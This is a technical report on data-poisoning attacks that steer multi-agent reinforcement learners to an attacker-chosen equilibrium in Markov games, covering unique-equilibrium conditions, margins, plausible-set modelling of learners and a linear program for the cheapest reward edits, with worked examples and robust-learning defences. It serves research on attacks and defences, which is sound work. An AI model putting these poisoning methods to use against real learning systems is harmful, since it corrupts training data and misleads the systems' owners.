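# Data poisoning that steers multi-agent reinforcement learners to a chosen equilibrium in Markov games

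## Markov games, learning from data, and what an attacker can change

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, list autonomous driving, traffic signals, cooperative robots and video games among its uses. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a system trains on so that it learns something its owner did not intend. In the problem this report covers, an outsider alters the rewards or other records from which a group of agents learns, so that the agents settle on a joint behaviour the outsider chose beforehand.

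The literature is small and consists mostly of theorems about a model, illustrated with toy games. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) knew of only one earlier paper on poisoning the rewards of several agents that learn from a fixed data set, their own *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They name board games, robot soccer and algorithmic trading as possible targets, and add that nobody had investigated the threat in any of these.

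### Games played over several steps

This work models the players' interaction as a Markov game, which is played over several steps. At each step, the players' joint action affects each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Most of this work uses the finite-horizon version, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each of n players, and a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. At step h, the players see the state s and choose actions simultaneously, giving a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Player i then receives a reward with mean Rᵢ(h, s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | h, s, a). The players' interests may coincide or conflict. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. A policy specifies a player's action, or the probability of each action, for every step and state.

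The smallest case has one state and one step. Wu and colleagues use this example in their 2023 paper, with Row's reward first in each cell:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Column does, Row earns exactly 1 more with action 1 than with action 2, and the same holds for Column.

Now add a second step. If both players chose action 2, they next play the same matrix with every payoff tripled; after any other joint action they play the original matrix again. At the last step both players do best with action 1, so the tripled game is worth 9 to each of them and the ordinary one 3. A player at step one has to add these future values to the immediate rewards, and the Q function is the bookkeeping for that. Qᵢ(h, s, a) is the total reward player i can expect from state s at step h after joint action a, if play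 then follows the stated policy or equilibrium. One computes it backwards, starting from the last step, where it equals the immediate reward:

Qᵢ(h, s, a) = Rᵢ(h, s, a) + Σ P(s′ | h, s, a) · Vᵢ(h+1, s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and Vᵢ(h+1, s′) is the value to player i of what the players do there. The stage game at a given state and step is the one-shot game whose payoffs are the Q values. At step one of the example it looks like this:

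| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
| Row plays 2 | 5, 4 | 9, 9 |

The immediate rewards at step one are still those of the first table, but the players now face a different decision. Action 1 is no longer the better choice against every action the other player might take, and (2, 2), the worst cell of the one-step game, is now the best. An attacker can likewise change the step-one decision by tampering with later rewards. Subtracting 6 from every reward recorded in the tripled game lowers its value to 3. The (2, 2) cell at step one then falls from 9 to 3, and action 1 is again the better choice for both players, even though no step-one reward has changed.

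### What counts as a solution

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no player gains by deviating alone, and it is strict if any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. The step-one stage game has two strict equilibria: (1, 1), worth 6 to each player, and (2, 2), worth 9. In a third equilibrium, worth about 5.67 to each player, each chooses action 1 with probability 5/6.

In a game with several steps, the usual refinement of Nash equilibrium is the Markov perfect equilibrium, a joint policy that plays a Nash equilibrium in every stage game, including those not reached in play. A Nash equilibrium of the whole game need not meet this condition. Suppose both players choose action 1 at step one, but would both choose action 2 in the tripled game. Neither player can reach the tripled game by deviating alone from (1, 1), so neither can gain by deviating. The joint policy is therefore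 a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, even though (2, 2) is not a Nash equilibrium of the tripled game. In 2024, Wu and colleagues excluded such equilibria as unrealistic for learning agents, because they require players to coordinate on, and commit to, behaviour in situations that never arise.

A dominant-strategy equilibrium is a stronger kind of equilibrium, a joint action in which each player's action is best whatever the others do. The pair (1, 1) is a dominant-strategy equilibrium in the one-step game but not in the two-step game. When such an equilibrium exists, a player can choose its best action without predicting what the others will do.

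Coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than Nash equilibrium. It is a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed action. Suppose a coin decides between (1, 1) and (2, 2) in the step-one game, so each player expects 7.5. A player who commits beforehand to action 2 gets 5 or 9, which averages 7, and one who commits to action 1 averages only 5. The coin flip is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because players choosing independently could not produce it. Researchers accept the weaker notion because it is easier to attain. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) note in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable for Markov games in general, and they use coarse correlated equilibrium instead. Wu (2024) writes in *Attacks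 and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games* that agents learning separately by standard methods can find an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but that with more players or mixed interests the general result guarantees only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Learning from a record, and learning by playing

An offline learner has a fixed data set and cannot try actions out. The data set holds K recorded episodes of H entries each, and every entry gives a state, a joint action and the rewards that followed. The simplest learner averages the recorded rewards for each combination of state and joint action, counts how often each next state followed it, and solves the estimated game. More careful learners put an interval around each average and use the ends of these intervals when choosing how to act. An interval's width typically shrinks like 1/√N,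 where N is the number of times the combination occurs. One data set is therefore compatible with many games. The plausible set contains every game, or Q function, that an attacker thinks the learners might infer from the data. Wu and colleagues call it the theory-of-mind set in their 2024 paper. Learners need not see the whole record. In the 2023 paper, each agent sees the joint actions but only its own rewards, which is enough for it to work out whether one of its actions is dominant.

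Online learners adjust their strategies as they play successive episodes. The standard assumption is that each agent is a no-regret learner, meaning its average loss approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The total regret of EXP3.P, a common no-regret algorithm, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

An offline learner cannot collect more data, so offline results rely on assumptions about coverage, which is how often each combination of state and joint action appears in the data. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, distinguish three levels. Full coverage (they write "uniform") includes every combination at every step. Unilateral coverage includes every combination that can occur when one player follows the equilibrium and the other plays any strategy. The weakest level covers only the equilibrium itself.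 In a single stage game with ten actions per player and a deterministic equilibrium, these levels require the data to include 100, 19 and 1 joint actions respectively.

Data on the optimal policy alone are enough for a single learner, but data on an equilibrium alone are not enough for two players. Cui and Du prove this with a pair of 2×2 zero-sum games. In both games Row receives 0.25 at (1, 1), 0.5 at (1, 2) and 0.75 at (2, 2), and Column loses the same amount. At (2, 1) Row receives 0 in the first game, where the only equilibrium is (1, 1), and 1 in the second, where the only equilibrium is (2, 2). A data set without the cell (2, 1) fits both games, and more records of the other three cells do not help tell them apart. The resulting error is measured by the Nash gap, the amount players could gain by deviating alone from the learned joint policy in the true game (Cui and Du add the two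 players' gains together). If both players mix their actions evenly, the gap is 0.25 in either game, and no other pair of strategies does better in both. Cui and Du conclude that unilateral coverage is necessary as well as sufficient for learning an equilibrium.

Attackers also need coverage, but around their own target. Wu and colleagues' 2024 attack assumes records of every joint action in which at least one player takes the target action, in every state and at every step. This is unilateral coverage with the target in place of the true equilibrium, but it is more demanding in one respect, because it requires records from every state. In the two-step example, no single deviation from constant (1, 1) leads to the tripled game, so a learner could do without records from that game, but an attacker who has to get every stage game right needs them. The dominant-strategy attack of the 2023 paper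 needs full coverage, because if even one combination is missing, it cannot succeed on some learners.

An adversary who can replace whole records, and not only the rewards in them, can also attack coverage. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, therefore treat good coverage in the clean data and good coverage in the corrupted data as separate assumptions. Their guarantees are weaker when only the clean data have good coverage.

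### What an attacker can change

The idea of forcing a chosen policy on a learner comes from work on single agents. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) let an attacker edit only the recorded rewards. The attacker tries to make a target policy the unique optimum by some margin while changing the rewards as little as possible. For a learner that keeps a table of states and actions, this is a convex optimisation problem with linear constraints, and it has a solution for any target policy. In their smallest example, which has two states, staying put gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and the attacker wants the learner always to move. With a margin of 1 and changes measured by the Euclidean norm, the smallest edit swaps the two rewards. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, extended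 the attack to transition probabilities and to agents that learn online. They also showed that the attacker only needs to compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single state. In their setting too, changing rewards is always enough to attack an agent that plans offline, but changing transitions is a harder problem and sometimes has no solution. The single-agent question is still not fully settled, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) takes it up for decision processes that are linear in known features.

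Attacks in games and the defences against them differ in what the adversary changes, when it makes the change, what it knows, what it wants, and how researchers measure its effort.

| Work | What changes | When | Adversary's knowledge | Aim | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | rewards of all players | before learning | the data, not the learners' algorithm | target as dominant-strategy equilibrium | sum of absolute reward changes (L1) |
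| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | rewards | before learning | the data and a rough model of the learners | target as the only Markov perfect equilibrium | L1 |
| Liu and Lai | rewards, actions or both | during learning | from the whole game to none of it | target policy, or the attacker's own reward | cumulative changes |
| Wu, online chapter | payoffs of the game | during learning | the game and the learners' regret rate | target joint action in nearly all rounds | cumulative changes |
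| Nika and colleagues, 2024 | whole records | before learning | the full data set | anything | fraction of samples |
| Nika and colleagues, 2026 | trajectories and preference labels | before learning | the full data set | anything | fraction of samples |

Reward poisoning changes only the rewards that the learners see. In the offline setting, the attacker alters the recorded data and leaves the game itself unchanged, whereas a designer in economic mechanism design changes the actual payoffs. In action poisoning, the attacker replaces an agent's action before the environment receives it, and the agent unknowingly credits the outcome to the action it had intended. A survey passage in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) places the manipulation of transitions in the broader category of environment poisoning. An attacker can also flip preference labels, which record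 which of two trajectories each agent prefers. The learner has to infer the rewards from these labels.

Poisoning happens before or during learning. Ma and colleagues contrast it with test-time attacks, which distort what a trained agent perceives without changing its policy.

Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues' attacker knows exactly how the learner builds its estimates. The attacker in the 2023 paper of Wu and colleagues assumes only that the learners solve some game that is plausible given the data, and that they never take dominated actions. The target must therefore be the solution to every plausible game, so with a larger plausible set the attacker may have to change the data more, and never less. For online attacks, Liu and Lai define three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole game. A grey-box attacker knows neither the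 game nor the agents' algorithms but has a target policy, and a black-box attacker must also discover the target, starting from a reward function of its own.

The attacker usually wants the agents to learn a target policy π†, which need not be an equilibrium of the true game. To ensure that they do, the attacker requires the target action's payoff to exceed that of every alternative by at least a margin ι. Liu and Lai also allow an attacker who maximises a private reward, for example by hurting one agent or favouring a subset. The purpose can be benign. In Wu's example, the Volunteer's Dilemma, a designer might alter payoffs so that everybody volunteers. Nika and colleagues leave the attacker's aim open in both of their papers, since a learner that withstands arbitrary corruption within a given budget also withstands steering towards a target within that budget. All these attackers are outside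 the game; one who is also a player has additional means and limits.

Attacks with the same L1 cost can alter very different numbers of records, as the one-step game shows. Suppose a data set holds 100 records of each of the four joint actions, and the attacker wants Row to prefer action 2 by a margin of 0.1 when Column plays 2. Row's average reward at (2, 2) must rise from 0 to 1.1. The attacker can add 1.1 to each of the 100 records, which has an L1 cost of 110 and alters a quarter of the data set. Adding 110 to a single record has the same L1 cost but alters only one record in 400. Both papers by Wu and colleagues allow for a bound on the size of rewards, which rules out the single large edit. Nika and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that a single extreme record can shift an average this much, and let their adversary replace a contamination fraction ε of the records with arbitrary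 ones.

Offline attacks can also use other cost functions. Wu and colleagues point out that any convex cost keeps the attacker's problem convex, and they give a cap on the number of changed entries as an example. That seems right only if the list of editable entries is fixed beforehand, because the number of changed entries is not a convex function when the attacker can choose which entries to change.

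An online attacker's cost accumulates over rounds. Liu and Lai define it as the number of overridden actions plus the absolute change in every altered reward, summed over agents, steps and episodes. They count an attack as efficient and successful if both this cost and the number of times agents depart from the target grow more slowly than the total number of steps T, which means the average interference per step approaches zero. In the online chapter of Wu's dissertation, the designer's cost includes only the payoffs of joint actions that the players choose, so drastic changes to the payoffs of joint actions they soon stop choosing add little to the total. An offline attacker who alters recorded rewards does not have this advantage.

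### From one learner to several

Wu and colleagues use the one-step game to show that an attacker who treats each agent as a lone learner and applies the older methods agent by agent makes unnecessary changes to the data. Suppose the target is (1, 1), which is already dominant, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. Suppose also that the data contain 10 records each of (1, 1) and (2, 2), and 90 each of (1, 2) and (2, 1). An observer who ignores Column's actions sees that Row averaged 1.2 with action 1 and 1.8 with action 2. Action 2 looks better only because Row used it mostly when Column was playing 1. A single-agent attack would change the data to reverse this ranking, even though no learner who sees the joint actions would believe it.

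Cruder attacks do no better. If the attacker rewrites every recorded action as the target action, the data contain nothing about the alternatives, and learners that penalise poor coverage may not adopt the target. Raising every reward recorded for the target to the maximum might work, but Wu and colleagues note that this would change the rewards more than necessary.

A single learner always has an optimal policy that is not random, but a game's only equilibrium may be random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wu counts this among the complications that do not arise in single-agent methods. He adds that some equilibria are hard to compute and others require the players to coordinate, so a target is useful to the attacker only if the learners can find it and carry it out.

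The most troublesome difference is that a game can have several equilibria with different values, like the 6 and the 9 in the two-step game, whereas a single learner's optimal policies all have the same value. If an attacker wants (1, 1) at step one and checks only that it is an equilibrium of the poisoned data, the agents may settle on (2, 2) instead. The attacker therefore has to rule out every other equilibrium.

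## Why the target must be the only equilibrium

Other equilibria are a problem for the attacker even in a two-player zero-sum game, where they all have the same value. This table gives Row's payoffs in such a game, and Column loses whatever Row wins:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | −3 |

Suppose an attacker wants the players to choose (1, 1), which is the only equilibrium in pure actions. Row gets 0 from either action while Column plays 1, so Row can also mix. If Row chooses action 2 with probability p, Column loses 0 by staying with action 1 and 1 − 4p by switching to action 2. Switching doesn't help Column when p is at most 1/4, so every such p gives an equilibrium with value 0. A learner can compute Row's strategy by linear programming, but the answer depends on the solver. The simplex method returns either p = 0 or p = 1/4,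 while an interior-point method usually returns a value in between.

The attacker can fix this with a small change, lowering Row's payoff at (2, 1) from 0 to −0.1. Row is then worse off playing action 2 against action 1, and (1, 1) becomes the only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

### The unique Nash set

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) built their attack on offline learners around this requirement. They first set it out in the preprint of that paper, *On Faking a Nash Equilibrium* by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023). For a one-shot game with payoffs R, let N(R) be the set of all its equilibria, pure and mixed. The unique Nash set of a pure joint action π contains every game in which π is the only equilibrium:

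U(π) = { R : N(R) = {π} }

For Markov games, U(π†) is the set of Q functions for which the target policy π† is the only Markov perfect equilibrium. An attack is certain to work if and only if every Q function in the plausible set belongs to U(π†). If even one does not, the learners may still reach the target, but only by luck. Wu and colleagues let a Q function be any table of numbers, including tables that no real Markov game could produce, because some learners estimate Q values directly without estimating rewards or transition probabilities.

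Using the definition directly would mean finding every mixed equilibrium of a game and checking that there is only one. Two-player zero-sum games have a much easier test, because a pure joint action is the only equilibrium if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. This test covers only pure targets, since a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them, which means a mixed equilibrium is never strict. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) uses other conditions for mixed targets.

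### Strict equilibria in zero-sum games

Let R(a₁, a₂) be the payoff to player 1, who wants it high, while player 2 wants it low. The joint action π = (π₁, π₂) is a strict equilibrium if

R(a₁, π₂) < R(π₁, π₂) < R(π₁, a₂) for every a₁ ≠ π₁ and every a₂ ≠ π₂.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the condition in this order in *The Game Changer Problem*. The main text of the 2023 preprint swaps the two outer terms, which would suit a minimising player 1. But player 1 maximises in the preprint's definition of the Q function, and its appendix uses the order given here.

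To see that a strict equilibrium is unique, suppose that π is strict and that (x, y) is also an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Then

R(x, π₂) ≤ R(π₁, π₂) ≤ R(π₁, y) ≤ R(x, y) ≤ R(x, π₂).

The first two inequalities hold because player 1 doesn't gain by switching from π₁ to x, and player 2 doesn't gain by switching from π₂ to y. The last two hold because neither player gains by leaving (x, y) for their part of π. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Equilibria of zero-sum games are interchangeable, meaning that if the players follow different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium with the same value. In particular, x earns as much against π₂ as π₁ does. But R(x, π₂) is an average of the payoffs R(a₁, π₂), and every action other than π₁ earns strictly less against π₂, so x must put all its probability on π₁. By the same reasoning, y puts all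 its probability on π₂, so (x, y) is π.

The preprint's appendix proves this direction in much the same way, although two of its inequalities have the players' actions swapped. It does not prove the converse, that a unique pure equilibrium must be strict.

If only one player has a tie, as in the opening example, the converse is easy. That player can move a little probability to the tied action without giving the opponent a reason to change, and this produces a second equilibrium. When both players have ties, it is less obvious that a second equilibrium exists. Take this game, again with Row's payoffs:

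| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Here too, (1, 1) is the only pure equilibrium. If Row moves a little probability to action 2 alone, Column can gain by playing 3, so Row has to move equal amounts to actions 2 and 3. Finding such a combination in a bigger game would require a search, but linear programming theory guarantees that one exists.

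Row solves a linear program, choosing the probabilities x that maximise the payoff Row can guarantee against every action of Column. Column solves the dual program, choosing y to minimise the most that Row can get. Both programs have the same optimal value, the value of the game, and the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal solutions. In every such pair, an action played with positive probability earns exactly the value. By the strict complementarity theorem, there is also at least one optimal pair (x\*, y\*) in which any action that Row never plays would earn Row strictly less than the value against y\*, and any action that Column never plays would cost Column strictly more than the value against x\*. If π is the only equilibrium, then (x\*, y\*) must be π itself. The players use only π₁ and π₂, so all their other actions are strictly worse, and π is strict. In the three-action game,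 both players use all three actions in such a pair, for instance with probability 1/3 each, so (1, 1) cannot be the only equilibrium.

The condition does not restrict joint actions in which both players deviate from the target. After the attacker's edit to the opening game, Row's payoff at (2, 2) could be 100 instead of −3, and (1, 1) would still be the only equilibrium. Unilateral coverage around the target is therefore enough for the attacker.

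### Several steps, and a margin

The result extends to Markov games by backward induction. At the last step, the one-shot theorem applies to each state separately. If the target is the only equilibrium in every state from step h+1 onwards, the value of each later state is the Q value of the target action there. These values determine the payoffs of the stage games at step h, so the theorem applies to them as well. Repeating this argument back to step one shows that a target that is strict in every stage game is the only Markov perfect equilibrium.

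For the converse, suppose the target is an equilibrium in every stage game but ties with some alternative in one of them. By the one-shot theorem, that stage game has a second equilibrium. The two equilibria have the same value because the game is zero-sum, so switching to the second leaves all earlier stage games unchanged. The whole game therefore has a second Markov perfect equilibrium.

Strict inequalities are awkward when the attacker wants the cheapest change. In the opening game any reduction of Row's payoff at (2, 1) is enough, however small, so no reduction is the smallest. Wu and colleagues therefore require a margin ι > 0 at every step h and in every state s:

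Q(a₁, π₂) + ι ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π₁, a₂) − ι for every a₁ ≠ π₁ and every a₂ ≠ π₂,

where Q stands for Q_h(s, ·) and π for the target action in that state. Any Q function that satisfies these inequalities is in the unique Nash set, and any member of the unique Nash set satisfies them if ι is small enough.

The inequalities are linear and finite in number. With 5 steps, 10 states and 10 actions per player, there are 900 of them, 18 for each stage game. They describe a polytope, a region with flat faces, which is bounded only if the rewards are. The region is also convex, so if the target is the only equilibrium of two zero-sum games by a margin of ι, it is also the only equilibrium of their average by that margin. The margin gives the attacker some protection against estimation error. If a learner's estimates of the Q values are all off by less than ι/2, the target is still a strict equilibrium of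 the estimated game, and therefore its only equilibrium.

The attacker can change Q values only by changing rewards. The value of a zero-sum game is generally not a linear function of its payoffs. For example, when the only equilibrium of a 2×2 game is mixed, the value is a ratio of two expressions in the payoffs. Inside the unique Nash set, however, the value of each stage game is the Q value of the target action. If the transition probabilities stay fixed, the Q values and the margin conditions are therefore linear in the rewards.

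### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, usually assuming that the behaviour is optimal. For a single agent with known transition probabilities, a policy π is optimal if Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. These Q values are linear in the rewards, so the reward functions that fit the behaviour also form a polytope. Wu and colleagues describe the unique Nash set as a generalisation of this polytope to several agents. If player 2 has only one action, the right-hand inequality drops out, and the remaining condition is that a single agent's policy is optimal by a margin. The linear constraints in Ma and colleagues' attack on a single learner describe the same kind of region.

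Inverse reinforcement learning uses the region to infer the true rewards from observed behaviour. This behaviour can be weak evidence because the usual inequalities allow ties, so a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. An attacker starts from behaviour that nobody has shown yet and uses the region to find the rewards closest to the recorded ones. The margin rules out rewards of zero everywhere, which would give learners no reason to prefer the target behaviour.

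### Learners who look for correlated equilibria

Some learners, such as the algorithms in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023), look for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria rather than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and tells each player only their own part of it, and no player gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. Under the weaker notions, learners could therefore have more equilibria to settle on besides the target.

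In a two-player zero-sum game, if the only Nash equilibrium π has Row always playing π₁ and Column always playing π₂, then π is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. To see this, take any coarse correlated equilibrium, and let v be Row's expected payoff in it, x the frequencies of Row's actions and y the frequencies of Column's. Row cannot gain by committing to a fixed action, so no action earns more than v against y. Column cannot gain either, so x earns at least v against every action of Column. Hence x guarantees Row at least v, y limits Row to at most v, and (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium. Since π is the only Nash equilibrium, Row always plays π₁ and Column always plays π₂, so the coarse correlated equilibrium is π.

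Han and colleagues briefly prove the same result for one-shot games, and Wu and colleagues state it for Markov perfect equilibria. The result for correlated equilibria is much older, and *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (Viossat, 2009) credits it to Forges (1990). The argument also shows that the three notions give the same value in two-player zero-sum Markov games but can allow different joint behaviour, which refines a remark in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* that they are equivalent in these games. For example, if every payoff is 0, using a coin flip to choose between (1, 1) and (2, 2) is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

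The target is the only coarse correlated equilibrium of the estimated game, so an attacker can use the same poisoned data against learners who seek a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. This includes agents who solve the estimated game by running no-regret algorithms against each other, since their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

### Games that are not zero-sum

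When the players' interests are not directly opposed, a strict equilibrium need not be unique, as in the two-step game with its equilibria worth 6 and 9. A simple coordination game has the same problem:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (1, 1) and (2, 2) are strict equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player plays action 1 with probability 1/3 and gets 2/3 on average. The proof for zero-sum games fails here because the equilibria are not interchangeable. If Row follows one pure equilibrium and Column follows the other, both get nothing.

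Suppose the attacker wants (2, 2). Even if the attacker increases its margin by raising both payoffs there to 10, (1, 1) remains an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone from (1, 1) still drops from 2 to 0. To remove (1, 1), the attacker has to make some deviation from it worthwhile. One way is to raise Row's payoff at (2, 1) from 0 to 3. Action 2 is then better for Row whatever Column does, Column's best reply is action 2, and (2, 2) is the only equilibrium. Raising Column's payoff at (1, 2) from 0 to 3 has the same effect with the roles reversed. But in the average of these two modified games, each player gets 1.5 by deviating alone from (1, 1) and 2 by staying, so (1, 1) is a strict equilibrium again. The games in which (2, 2) is the only equilibrium therefore do not form a convex set, and the attacker cannot describe them all with one list of linear inequalities.

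Han and colleagues remark that without the zero-sum restriction, it is hard even to determine whether a given game has a unique equilibrium. They instead make each player's target action strictly dominant, which is more than uniqueness requires but brings back linear conditions. In games with several steps, if a later stage game has two equilibria with different values, the Q values at earlier steps depend on which equilibrium the players expect.

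With two players, a pure equilibrium must still be strict to be the only equilibrium. Viossat cites a result of Jansen (1981) that if a two-player game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is quasi-strict, which means that each player uses every one of their best responses with positive probability. In a pure equilibrium each player uses just one action, so that action is their only best response and the equilibrium is strict.

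With three players, a tiny change in the rewards can stop an equilibrium from being the only one. Viossat gives an example from Eilon Solan in which each player has two actions. If all three choose their first action, each gets 1. Otherwise, player 2 gets 1 for choosing differently from player 1, player 3 for choosing differently from player 2, and player 1 for choosing differently from player 3. A player who doesn't gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose their first action, yet a player who deviates alone still gets 1. Suppose player 3 instead gets 1 − ε for deviating alone, where ε is any small positive number. Then the game has infinitely many equilibria, because player 1 can use the second action with any probability below ε/(1 + ε) while the others keep to their first. An attacker who installed an equilibrium of this kind could lose it to a tiny error in the learners'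 estimates.

A unique correlated equilibrium is more robust than a unique Nash equilibrium. Viossat proves that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, however many people play it, then this equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium and is quasi-strict. Every game with sufficiently similar payoffs then has just one correlated equilibrium too. Solan's game must therefore have correlated equilibria besides its one Nash equilibrium, so learners that look for correlated equilibria could miss the target even without estimation error. A target that is strictly dominant for every player avoids both problems because it is the game's only correlated equilibrium.

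## Computing the cheapest poisoned data set in a zero-sum game

An attack is certain to succeed only if it brings the whole plausible set inside the unique Nash set, and the attacker wants the cheapest edits that do so. Wu and colleagues write this problem as

minimise C(D, D†) subject to T(D†) ⊆ U(π†),

where D is the original data set, D† is the poisoned one, C is the attack cost and T(D†) is the plausible set for the poisoned data. To solve it, the attacker has to predict what the learners will make of each possible edit.

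### What the learners might infer

A learner that averages the recorded rewards and solves the estimated game has the simplest plausible set. In a one-shot game, it estimates the reward of joint action a as R̂(a), the average of the N(a) rewards recorded for that action, or 0 if there are none. In a game with several steps, it treats all next states as equally likely after a combination of state and joint action that never occurs in the data. All equilibria of the estimated game have the same value, so the plausible set contains only one Q function.

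A more cautious learner allows for estimation error. The algorithm of Cui and Du keeps a pessimistic estimate for each player. Pessimism for Row means assuming low payoffs, while pessimism for Column, who loses what Row wins, means assuming high ones. Wu and colleagues represent such a learner in a one-shot game by two payoff tables:

R̂(a) − c/√N(a) and R̂(a) + c/√N(a).

The constant c determines how cautious the learner is. With c = 1, the bonus is 0.5 for a joint action with 4 records, 0.1 for one with 100 and 0.01 for one with 10,000. The attacker has to make the target the only equilibrium of both tables.

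A third kind of learner might solve any game in a confidence region, where each mean reward is within a radius ρᴿ of the recorded average and each distribution over next states is within a distance ρᴾ of the observed frequencies. The plausible set is then infinite.

Wu and colleagues describe this last set as a polytope with exponentially many corners. That is correct for a single stage game if the values of later states are fixed, but the whole set need not be convex. Suppose a joint action leads to state A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to state B, and that each state is worth between 0 and 1. The action can be worth 0.6 if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, or if A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. Averaging these two cases makes both states worth 0.5 but leaves the action worth 0.6, which no transition probabilities can produce. The attack still works despite this error,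 because the attacker replaces the plausible set with a simpler one that contains it.

### The one-step problem

Suppose rewards must lie between −b and b. For every record k, the attacker chooses a poisoned reward r†ₖ in this range to minimise the L1 cost Σ|r†ₖ − rₖ|. Absolute values are not linear, so the attacker uses a standard linear programming reformulation. It adds a variable tₖ for each record, requires tₖ to be at least r†ₖ − rₖ and at least rₖ − r†ₖ, and minimises the sum of the tₖ. At the optimum, each tₖ equals the absolute change |r†ₖ − rₖ|.

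The attacker does not change the recorded actions, so the counts N(a) stay fixed and the averages are linear in the poisoned rewards. To move the average for joint action a by δ, the attacker has to change its recorded rewards by N(a)·|δ| in total, however the change is divided among the records. If the new average is between −b and b, the change can always be divided so that every reward stays within those bounds.

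For a learner that averages rewards, the only other constraints are the margin conditions, which require every deviation from the target to be at least ι worse for the player who deviates.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. The data set has one record for each of five joint actions, and the attacker wants both players to choose Rock. These are Row's recorded rewards:

| | Column plays Rock | Column plays Paper | Column plays Scissors |
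|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Row plays Paper | 1 | no record | no record |
| Row plays Scissors | −1 | no record | no record |

Paper tempts both players away from the target. Row would get 1 instead of 0 by switching to it, and Column would hold Row to −1. Scissors tempts neither. With ι = 0.01, the linear program returns this data set:

| | Column plays Rock | Column plays Paper | Column plays Scissors |
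|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Rock | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Row plays Paper | −0.01 | no record | no record |
| Row plays Scissors | −1 | no record | no record |

The attack changes two rewards by 1.01 each, or 2.02 in total. Either player now loses 0.01 by switching to Paper. The values that the learners fill in for the four empty cells make no difference.

No attack can succeed with a smaller total change to the rewards. Let x be the poisoned reward for (Rock, Rock). Row's reward must be at most x − 0.01 at (Paper, Rock) and at least x + 0.01 at (Rock, Paper), so the second reward must exceed the first by at least 0.02, whatever x is. In the original data it is 2 lower, so the attacker has to close a gap of 2.02, and each unit of change to either reward closes one unit of the gap. Changing x doesn't help. Raising x reduces the change needed to deter Row from Paper, but it increases the change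 needed to deter Column from Paper by the same amount, and the change to x itself adds to the total. For any x between −0.99 and 0.99, the total is 2.02 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0.

Changing the target's reward is sometimes best. If Row had two tempting alternatives and Column had none, each one-unit increase in the target's reward would reduce the change needed elsewhere by two units, until Column's alternatives also became tempting.

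Wu and colleagues compare the optimal attack with a simple one that requires no optimisation. The simple attack sets the target's reward to 0, the rewards for Row's deviations to −b and the rewards for Column's deviations to b. With b = 1, it changes the same two rewards in the example by 2 each, so its cost is 4. The optimal attack's cost is 2 + 2ι, which approaches 2 as the margin ι shrinks but never reaches it.

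### Replacing the plausible set with a box

When the learner uses a confidence region, the plausible set can contain infinitely many games, and the attacker cannot write separate constraints for each one. Wu and colleagues therefore enclose the plausible set in a box, which gives each entry of the Q function its own interval. If the whole box lies in the unique Nash set, so does the plausible set.

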